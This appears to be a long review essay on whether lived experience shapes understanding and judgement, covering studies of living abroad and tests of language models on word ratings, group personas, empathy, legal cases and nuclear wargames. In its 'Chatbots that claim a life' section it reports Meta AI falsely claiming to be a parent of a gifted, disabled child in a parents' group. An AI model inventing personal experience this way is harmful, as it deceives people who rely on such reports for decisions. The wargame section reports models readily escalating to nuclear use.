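In *When Familiarity Breeds Accuracy*, Elfenbein and Ambady (2003) asked people to identify the emotions in photographs of Chinese and American faces. The participants included Chinese people in China, Chinese people living in the United States, Chinese Americans and Americans with no Asian background. They were faster and more accurate with faces from groups they had more contact with. Tibetans living in China and Africans living in the United States also did better with faces from the country they lived in than with faces from another foreign country. This suggests that living among people helps an outsider to read them. However, the study tested correct description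 rather than judgement, and a photograph of a face is much easier to interpret than a laugh on the telephone.

In *Cultural Borders and Mental Barriers* (2009), Maddux and Galinsky measured time spent living abroad separately from time spent travelling. They gave business students a candle, some matches and a box of drawing pins, and asked them how to fix the candle to a wall so that it would burn without dripping wax on the floor. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and use it as a shelf. Students who had lived abroad for longer were more likely to find it, but time spent travelling made no difference. In a second study, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. No price could satisfy both sides, so they had to find another term, such as a future job for the seller. Pairs who had lived abroad for longer reached a deal more often.

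In a later study in the same paper, the relation between living abroad and creativity depended on how far people had adapted to the other culture. That would explain why travel didn't help, since a tourist can get by for two weeks without changing any habits. But people who adapt readily may have been more flexible before they left. To address this, Maddux and Galinsky asked people who had lived abroad to recall either that experience or something else just before a creative task. Those who recalled living abroad performed better. This kind of experiment can show that remembering time abroad affects creativity, but not that living there does. Psychologists have also had trouble repeating many findings about brief reminders of this kind.

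Flexible thinking can have worse results when the task is moral. In *The Dark Side of Going Abroad* (2017), Lu and colleagues report eight studies with more than 2,200 participants. In one, they gave French secondary-school students a puzzle task on which they could cheat, once before they went to study abroad and twice afterwards. About 30% cheated before they left, and nearly half did on each later occasion. Across the studies, people who had been to more countries were more likely to behave dishonestly, but the length of time they had spent abroad did not predict dishonesty. Lu and colleagues attribute the effect to moral relativism, the belief that right and wrong depend on one's culture. The change in the students looks like a loss, because no country's customs required them to lie about a puzzle. In other cases, someone who has seen decent people live by different rules may be right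 to hold some of his own less rigidly, such as rules about what to wear to a funeral.

Young Mormon missionaries don't choose where the church sends them, which creates a natural experiment on the effects of living in different parts of the world. *Contact and Commitment to Development* (Crawfurd, 2021) compared people who had served two-year missions in Africa, Asia or Latin America with those sent to Europe. Those sent to the poorer regions later reported more interest in global poverty, but they were no more likely to support government aid or more immigration, or to give money to international causes. All of them had been willing to go on a mission, so the comparison can't show how they differed from people who stayed at home.

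## Tests of what language models grasp about lives they have not led

Researchers can ask a language model what people perceive, feel or think, and compare its answers with people's own. If (b) applies to machines, the model's answers should be wrong, especially about things people learn mostly from experience. Models change quickly, so a failure in 2023 is weak evidence about a model built in 2026. But a success in 2023 still shows that a system with no lived experience could do the task.

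### Ratings of words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on scales, such as how pleasant a flower is, or how much they experience one by smelling it or through movements of their torso. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate 4,442 words on the same scales. They then compared each model's ranking of the words with people's, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

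The typical correlation between the models' ratings of words and people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on scales such as pleasantness, excitement and how easily people can picture a thing. On scales for the senses and movement, it was 0.35 and 0.57. Both models' correlations were above 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 and 0.58 for how much people use a foot or leg in experiencing something.

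People also disagree with each other about such ratings, particularly odd ones like the role of the torso. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), therefore compares each model with individual people. It also adds two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less well than two people agree with each other. They found no sign of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales not directly about the body, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. The six such comparisons for the senses and movement all involved GPT-4.

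Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Its advantage was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, and on the visual scale the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images made the difference. That is plausible, but OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ. Gemini was also trained on images, but it didn't match people on any of the sensory or movement scales.

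The explanation may be that people often write about whether they like flowers but seldom about which muscles they use to pick one. Similarly, Kim and Bedny's blind participants perhaps seldom heard anyone mention that bananas are yellow.

Models might be able to improve on these low scores without a body. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) discusses earlier work in which researchers trained a model further on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn particular words. The training adjusted the model's parameters to bring its estimates closer to the human ratings, and the estimates improved substantially. The paper raises the same method as a cheaper alternative to training on images and other sensory data. If the method worked for touch and movement, and the model also improved on words outside its training set, it would have learned about bodily experience from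 a kind of numerical testimony.

### What comes to mind

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models produce without that help. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Psychologists had already done this with people. Someone asked about justice, for example, might think of a courtroom, the anger of being cheated, a quarrel between brothers or the word "law".

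Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. The researchers then checked whether a model gave emotional answers, for example, to the same words as people did. A second experiment used 236 abstract words and different categories, and a third collected ratings on 14 scales, much as Xu's study had. The table gives the best model's average correlation with people and an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree.

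| Task | Best model and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing properties, the models gave far more verbal associations than people and far fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, although different companies had built them. Larger models were no closer to people on this task, but they were closer on the rating task.

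Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions of meaning when asked about them, but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. They found further support by separating the internal activity of Google's Gemma models into simpler features. Some features tracked whether a word related to the senses or to social life, and strengthening one of these made the model list more properties of that kind.

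The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 probably makes the models look worse than they are. The higher figure is for the averages of whole groups, and no single person would agree that well with a group. Translation may also have lowered the models' results in the first experiment, where they received English translations of German words, but the second experiment gave a similar result with no mention of translation. Machine sorting of the answers doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the correlations changed by only about 0.01 when human coders checked three models' answers.

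A more serious problem for (b) is that the model was asked what came to mind, and a machine can answer that correctly without answering as a person would. Testing (b) would require asking the model to predict what people would list. The results for ratings suggest that the model would do considerably better on such a test, but its tendency to leave out feelings could still matter in use. A woman who asks a chatbot what retirement involves may hear less about boredom than a retired neighbour would tell her, unless she asks about it.

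### Speaking as a member of a group

Companies already sell simulated people for market research, and social scientists have tried using language models in place of survey participants. A model told to answer as a blind woman would have to know what blind women say about themselves. It might instead give what sighted people imagine that a blind woman would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared the two possibilities for 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability:

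1. They collected answers from 100 members of a group, who spoke for themselves.
2. They collected answers to the same questions from 100 people outside the group, who answered as they thought a member would.
3. They told a language model to answer as a member of the group and collected 100 of its answers.
4. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers got similar numbers.
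5. For each of the model's answers, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest answer by a member and to the nearest answer by an outsider.
6. If the model's answers were reliably closer to the outsiders', they concluded that the model was imitating outsiders.

They repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity and with four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They ran the models in July and August 2023. The table shows how often the models were reliably closer to outsiders for three of the groups. One question was about what it is like to belong to the group, and two others were about subjects where membership might affect a person's view, such as immigration.

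| Group | What it is like to belong | Views on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the other subjects, the models were also closer to outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for people aged 18 to 26. Wang and colleagues do not single out people aged 59 to 77. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because answers hardly differed between groups. The comparisons in each cell apply six measures to the same answers, so they aren't independent, but agreement between the measures makes it less likely that any one of them produced the result.

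For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said its view might differ because it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border or the faces of people seeking entry. A blind person asked about immigration is more likely to think about immigration than about not seeing, which is what a sighted person thinks about when imagining blindness. Like the sighted pretenders in Arsal's study, the model got the details wrong, in this case by adding one that few blind people would think to mention.

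Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the text that models learn from. A blind man who writes about immigration online seldom mentions that he is blind, so nothing connects his opinion with blindness. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. The explanation also fits White Americans, who rarely mention being White, though other people do. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre, because names often appear next to what their owners wrote. For Black men and women, the model's answers often moved closer to group members' own, though not all the way.

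On this account, the models make mistakes because they fail to identify whose testimony they were trained on, not because they lack an experience. Developers could reduce this problem by training on text that identifies its authors. Wang and colleagues expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same problem, but made no claim about models trained on text labelled by author. All four models they tested are now several generations old, so the counts may not describe current systems, but anyone with a few hundred participants could repeat the comparison.

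The models' answers also varied less than people's did, which the researchers call flattening. They attribute this to the training measure, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful. A model scores best on that measure by giving each possible continuation its true probability, so if one widow in ten writes that she felt relieved, the model should give relief a probability of about one in ten. Later training, in which raters choose the answers they like, seems at least as likely to remove unusual answers. Whatever the cause, someone who asks such a model what widows feel may never learn that some of them are relieved.

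### Empathy tests designed for people

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 language models several standard psychological tests of how well people recognise emotions. In one, the test-taker reads short descriptions of situations and chooses the emotion the person in each is most likely to feel. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 80% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Psychology students at the University of Sydney had averaged 71%. These three models also got perfect scores on stories involving white lies and double bluffs, but the people they outperformed were children aged 5 to 12.

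Results for photographs of eyes were more uneven. GPT-4o named 83% of the emotions correctly, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 40% correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 81% of the angry eyes but only 6% of the happy ones. Doing well on written situations evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on faces, at least in models from 2024.

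These tests concern (b) only in a general form. In the test of situations, the correct answer is the emotion people typically feel, according to a theory of emotions. Someone who gets every item right knows that people usually feel regret after a mistake, but may not know whether a particular person regrets hers. Psychologists have also used such tests for years, so the questions or discussions of them may be in the models' training data.

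To measure affective empathy, Williams and Rosman used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how often they have certain feelings, such as being upset when someone else is treated badly. Psychology students average about 44.5 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, and five of the models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have much less affective empathy than people.

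The scores can't support this. Half the questionnaire's 16 items describe a lack of empathy, and on those, answering "never" earns full marks. A model that denied ever having any feeling, by answering "never" to every item, would therefore score 32. To score 0 by answering the questions, it would have to describe itself as always indifferent to other people's misfortunes. More likely, the models replied that they had no feelings, or gave no usable answer, and the researchers recorded zero. A high score would be no better evidence than a model's claim to know bereavement. A developer can also raise or lower the score by training the model to describe itself differently, without changing anything else it does.

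Questionnaires of this kind don't predict very well what people do either. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people comfort someone in trouble in typed conversations. Participants' descriptions of their own general empathy had no relation to how empathically they wrote.

### Replies to people in distress

Many people now tell chatbots about their troubles, and readers consistently rate the chatbots' replies as more empathic than human ones. A 2026 meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues combined 19 results, all favouring the models, and found an average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues cite this result in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) and try to explain it by examining what the replies contain.

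In their first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, as did human writers with a background in psychology. Independent readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than the humans', by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers then marked which of ten tactics each phrase used, such as restating what the person said, saying their feelings are understandable, giving advice or asking a question.

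The models' replies followed much the same order:

1. An expression of sympathy, which the model sometimes omits.
2. Restatement of the person's situation, alternating with reassurance that their feelings make sense.
3. Sometimes a word of encouragement or sympathy.
4. Advice and information, tied back to what the person said.
5. More reassurance or encouragement, or another way of looking at the problem, followed by more advice. The model may go through this step twice.

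Between 83% and 90% of the models' replies matched this template, which accounted for most of the text in the matching replies. Of the human writers' replies, 40% matched. The researchers then tried the template on replies that three newer models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, wrote to 1,000 other posts. It matched 60% to 83% of them, but only 6% of the top-rated replies that Reddit users had written.

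A reply that follows a template can still be right. Most people who write to strangers about a bereavement are sad, and telling them so is seldom a mistake. A template that restates the person's own words is also hard to get wrong, because it looks like understanding and commits the writer to little. If the emigrant father wrote that he had just moved to South Africa at 75, a model might tell him that it is natural to feel lonely after such a big change and suggest that he join a club. Readers would probably find this kind, whether or not they knew that he was having a wonderful time.

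Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the models rarely asked questions. In the first study, questions appeared in 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama's and 1% of Qwen's. People judge others more accurately by asking them directly than by imagining their point of view, so replying without asking is a poor way to find out how somebody feels. This may be easy to correct, because the researchers asked for a single reply of limited length, and a model in a longer conversation has more reason to ask questions.

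The models in that study never mentioned an experience of their own. The hired writers did so in 17% of replies, and Reddit users in 68%. Talking about an experience is the most obvious way to use it, but experts don't always welcome this. The scoring system that Kumar's team used deducts points when a supporter shifts the conversation to herself. Ratcliffe's man who tells a grieving woman that he knows just how she feels would score badly. The models' advantage may come partly from having no experiences of their own to talk about.

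### Being rated empathic and being right

The raters in Gueorguieva's study had not written the posts, so they could judge whether a reply sounded understanding but could not know what the writer had felt. Even people judging whether they themselves have been understood are unreliable. Hodges found that new mothers felt better understood by some women than by others, though those women guessed their thoughts no more accurately.

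Other research on models and empathy uses expert judgment as the standard. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar's team asked three experts and three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the experts typically agreed with each other at 0.58 and with Gemini at 0.60. Models can therefore judge whether a reply is empathic about as well as experts can. The researchers deliberately did not assess how well the supporters understood the other person. The experts agreed less about whether a supporter had demonstrated understanding (0.43) than about whether the supporter had given unwanted advice (0.69), perhaps because advice is easier to identify in text.

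In some of these conversations, a language model played the person in trouble, so there were no real feelings to check. The 968 people in Kumar's later experiment also comforted a model, which played someone who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. Of these participants, 91% found the troubles largely or very realistic, but the experiment did not establish whether people who had been through them would agree. Among participants who received personal feedback from another model on how to respond, 22% reliably improved at expressing empathy, compared with 3% of those without feedback. They had at most three conversations of four minutes each, so people can apparently learn to sound more understanding without learning much about anyone's life.

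A direct test of (b) would measure a model's empathic accuracy. Researchers could give transcripts of Israelashvili's videos to a language model, to people who had been through something similar and to people who hadn't, and compare all their ratings with the speaker's own. The people should read transcripts too, because hearing the speaker's voice would give them an advantage over the model that has nothing to do with experience.

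The test should also include several speakers who had been through the same event, such as a partner's cheating, but reacted differently. Otherwise a model could do quite well by relying on stereotypes, as observers of the new mothers did. With different reactions to the same event, it would have to tell which woman was mainly ashamed and which was mainly angry. If it did this as well as people who had been cheated on, that would be strong evidence against (b), regardless of how sympathetic it seemed.

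### When people learn that a machine wrote it

Readers prefer the models' replies most clearly, and perhaps only, when they don't know who wrote them. People rate a model's text higher than a person's when the supposed author is the same, but they rate the same text lower when they think a machine wrote it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments that found this drop in ratings, including one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), and Kumar and colleagues report that most people feel less heard and supported once they learn that a message came from an AI. Perry's experiments are of the same kind. The lower ratings in all these studies don't bear on (b), because the label doesn't change what the reply says.

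The label matters to developers, though, because someone who opens a chatbot usually knows what it is. Ratings by readers who don't know may therefore overstate how much comfort it gives. But people who choose to confide in a chatbot may mind the label less than participants who don't expect it. A company could also avoid the drop in ratings by hiding the label, or by letting a chatbot talk as though it had lived a life.

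### Chatbots that claim a life

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked whether anyone had experience of the city's gifted programmes with a "2e" child (both gifted and disabled). The top-ranked answer came from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. It claimed to have such a child, praised the teachers at a named public school and said it had heard mixed reviews of another programme. *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (404 Media) confirmed that the post was real. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, published screenshots of it.

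When members of the group objected, the chatbot apologised and wrote that it was "just a large language model" without experiences or children, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The comments later disappeared. Meta had set the chatbot to answer in groups if someone invited it or if nobody answered a question within an hour. In a forum near Boston for giving things away, it offered a camera and an air conditioner that it said it had never used. Meta responded that the technology was new and might not always respond as the company intended.

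When a parent asks a forum whether anyone has experience of something, the most likely reply begins with somebody's child, and a model trained to continue text will tend to produce such a reply. The school's teachers may well be as good as the chatbot claimed. But the parent had asked for experience because a report from someone who has been through a thing is often a better guide than a description, as Gilbert found with speed dates. The chatbot's answer looked like such a report but was based on no child's experience, so it lacked that advantage. A reader who believed it would still have given it more weight than a summary of the school's website.

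Developers now have rules about how their chatbots present themselves. Anthropic's constitution forbids its Claude models to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, or to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. The blogger Zvi quotes the rule in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI deliberately gives ChatGPT no fictional backstory, so it has no invented child to mention.

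Anthropic's rule is about being taken for a person, which is not quite the same as inventing an experience. Everyone in the Facebook group could see that the comment came from "Meta AI", but it was still a false report. A general duty of honesty would cover that case better. Rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its rulebook is partly a target, and that it isn't claiming its models already follow it perfectly. The replies Gueorguieva's team collected are more encouraging. One of the three models that never mentioned an experience of its own was Llama 3.1, which Meta released a few months after the incident.

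An honest chatbot could still have helped the parent by searching for what parents of such children had written about the school and sharing it, with attribution and links. The parent could then have written to one of them and asked what the teachers did when the child fell behind.

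## Tests of how language models judge in court cases and wars

To test (c) rather than (b), researchers have given language models cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments, and international crises of the kind that presidents face. The models often decided differently from people, and in the crises they did things that most people would find alarming. As with the leaders who had seen combat, a different decision isn't necessarily better or worse, and something other than a lack of experience may explain the difference.

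### A war-crimes appeal

The legal experiments were first run on people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real war-crimes appeal. The case materials made the defendant seem either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the law, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a precedent. The judges' decisions depended strongly on how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than sympathy. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the judges with 91 elite American law students, who followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy.

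Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, but neither made it act more like a judge. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that the language model Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

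It is less clear whether this made GPT-4o a worse judge. Posner and Saran say that may depend on questions about the nature of law that have stumped scholars for centuries. They also observe that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges, which suggests that a model that decides like them isn't either. This argument is weak, because students who are unfit to run a courtroom may still be right about one appeal. Spamann and Klöhn simply describe the effect of sympathy as bias. The facts they chose about the defendant were legally irrelevant, so it is hard to see how a judge could show wisdom by relying on those facts. A wise judge might notice that a precedent would have a cruel result in a case nobody had foreseen, but the experiment didn't test for that.

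The students are more useful for working out what caused the difference. They had bodies, families and twenty-odd years of life, yet they decided as GPT-4o did. Like the model, they knew the law mainly from reading. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning in published opinions, without the motives and pressures behind it. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant seldom writes that down, but a new colleague can learn about it by working with her.

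Professional practice may therefore explain the gap better than embodiment does. If so, the gap gives (c) little support, because judging war criminals doesn't give a judge the experience of being one, or of being a victim. The judges' experience is more like that of Watanabe's physiotherapists, who knew paralysis from years of treating it. But the comparison doesn't rule out a role for lived experience, which might be necessary for deciding as judges do, even if it isn't enough. Most federal judges are also decades older than most law students, so they have lived longer as well as practiced more. Aristotle thought the young could master geometry but not practical wisdom, so he might have expected the students to go by the rules.

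### A car accident with a legal answer

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a second study by Posner and Saran, used a case with a clearer legal answer. The case came from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges to decide a claim arising from a car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether damages were capped. Some had to follow a fixed rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a looser standard, which favours the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

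GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The judges probably weren't guessing, even though choosing between the two states at random would have given them about the same score. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applied in half the cases and every judge ignored it, they would score 50% despite all deciding the same way for the same reason.

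If good judgement here means applying the law, GPT-5, with no experience of life, did much better than judges with plenty of it, which counts against (c). But many of the judges did better than GPT-5 if good judgement means compensating an injured person fully when a cap seems unjust. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying the looser standard may be using discretion the law allows. GPT-5's perfect score calls for some caution because accounts of the judges' experiment have been available since 2021 and may be in its training data.

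Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy influenced the 61 judges, which also weakens the contrast from the war-crimes case. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, reports only some bias towards plaintiffs. The evidence that experienced judges respond to a sympathetic defendant where a machine follows the rules therefore comes largely from 31 judges, about eight for each version of one case. There is more evidence that judges follow the law less closely than expected. *Judges in the lab* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) again reported no effect of precedent, and *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) describes the effect of law in the few direct experiments as "puzzlingly weak".

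### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided short cases in which legal rules could conflict with justice, as did laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Unlike people, the models hardly changed their decisions when they had to give reasons or were given precedents. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, but were still far more rigid than people.

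Suppose a lease says that a tenant who pays late must leave, and a widow pays a day late because she was at her husband's funeral. A model that behaved this way would evict her if told to apply the law. If told to do justice, it would let her stay but might ignore the deadline for other tenants too. Most people would probably let her stay and still expect her to pay on time next month.

This is the legal result closest to Groff and Symons's prediction that a machine would be unable to see when a rule should give way. It also makes professional practice a less complete explanation, because the laypeople balanced law and justice without having sat as judges. Perhaps ordinary life teaches people to balance the two, and law school teaches students to stop for a while. That would fit what laypeople, students, judges and models did, but it is only a guess, because it combines experiments with different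 cases and instructions.

The instructions may be a simpler explanation. Developers train models to do what users ask, and the researchers asked them to decide by either law or justice. The human participants seem to have followed their instructions less closely. If GPT-4o disregards legal rules when told to decide by justice, then the blog post on *Judge AI* was wrong to conclude from the model's behaviour that formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. A more informative test would be to train a model on cases in which judges made exceptions and explained why, then see whether it made sensible exceptions in new cases.

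People also seem readier than language models to give up something they are entitled to. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes contract experiments in which people sometimes waived their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party was in genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as the right thing to do. The researchers call this an "empathy gap". The fact that GPT-4o had nothing to lose doesn't explain the gap very well, since having nothing at stake should make it easier to be generous.

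Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Consistent decisions can seem accurate when they are scored against an average. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences proposed by models with the average of sentences given by judges, and all the models came closer to that average than the judges did. If three judges give two, four and nine years for the same burglary, the average is five years. The judges' sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average, and a model's sentence of six years differs by only one. The model would score better even if the judge who gave two years was the only one who had noticed something important about the burglar.

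### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games. A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
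3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war.
4. Both moves took effect at once. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and only the side it happened to knew that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how far each model escalated.

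| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both times by accident) |

No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, even the minimal concession. The mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne adds that when one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war.

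One might expect someone who had buried a friend, or had children to lose, to have backed down at least once. People drew similar conclusions long before chatbots. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Emery on earlier wargames, in which computer assistance could lead to more use of nuclear weapons. The assumed explanation was that computers lack moral values and human empathy.

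The models lacked lived experience in every game, so this can't explain why their behaviour changed from one game to another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so either the deadlines or something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. Missing experience might still explain why all three models used nuclear weapons so readily overall, but testing that would require a comparison with people, and no people played.

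The game also gave the players reasons to fight. In some scenarios, backing down risked losing allies, or the regime's survival was at stake, and one of the two leaders was profiled as a risk-taker. Each game ended in a knockout or a count of who was ahead. Nothing happened after the last turn, so a player about to lose had nothing to gain by holding back. People playing a board game will throw away their armies on the last turn for the same reason.

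### What strategists write down

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that the escalation is unsurprising given what models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and strategists have written much less about how to tolerate defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only an enemy who believes it, while officials discuss their doubts in private.

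This resembles Posner's point about the official story of law. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his officials hid this for years. Anyone who knew only what the government said at the time would have concluded that standing firm had been enough to end the crisis. Historians have since written about the concession at length, and models have presumably read some of this work, so gaps in the record are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

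Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know how much such things influence a model. Developers could test this by further training two copies of a model, one on accounts of retreats, compromises and wars that ended early, and the other on the same amount of other military history. They could then repeat Payne's games with both copies. If only the first made concessions, it would have learned to do so from the accounts, without living through the events they describe.

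Panda and Reddie also object that games between models are evidence about models but weak evidence of how people would act in a nuclear crisis. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so people lack some of the relevant experience too. Leaders who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 have had to rely on testimony, briefings and imagination. If lived experience restrained them, it was experience of something else, such as conventional war or family life. But heads of state who had seen combat started about as many disputes as those who had never served.

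### Human experts and repeated questions

The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people in the same war game. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during an imagined clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

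These models, now long out of date, were poor at imitating particular people, which concerns (b) rather than (c). Their simulated teams behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis, perhaps because it gave more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so a model that chose differently from the experts was not necessarily wrong.

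In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of running a game. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate, with five options from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of a scenario five times. Individual models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

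GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's. It chose nuclear use in no more than 1.9% of its answers to Jensen's questions, yet used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. A game offers more opportunities, since Payne's lasted about 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had used nuclear weapons with a probability of 1.9% on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of its doing so at least once in a game would have been

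1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The number of turns could therefore explain some of the difference. The rest presumably came from other features of the games, such as deadlines and an opponent who was also escalating.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. When a model changes its answer to the same question from one run to the next, we can learn little about its judgement from a single answer, and even less about what it lacks. The answers also depended on the country. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they stress that there is no correct answer to grade against. A model that recommends more nuclear threats to North Korea may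 be repeating what people write about that country, or it may be right about what would serve North Korea's government.

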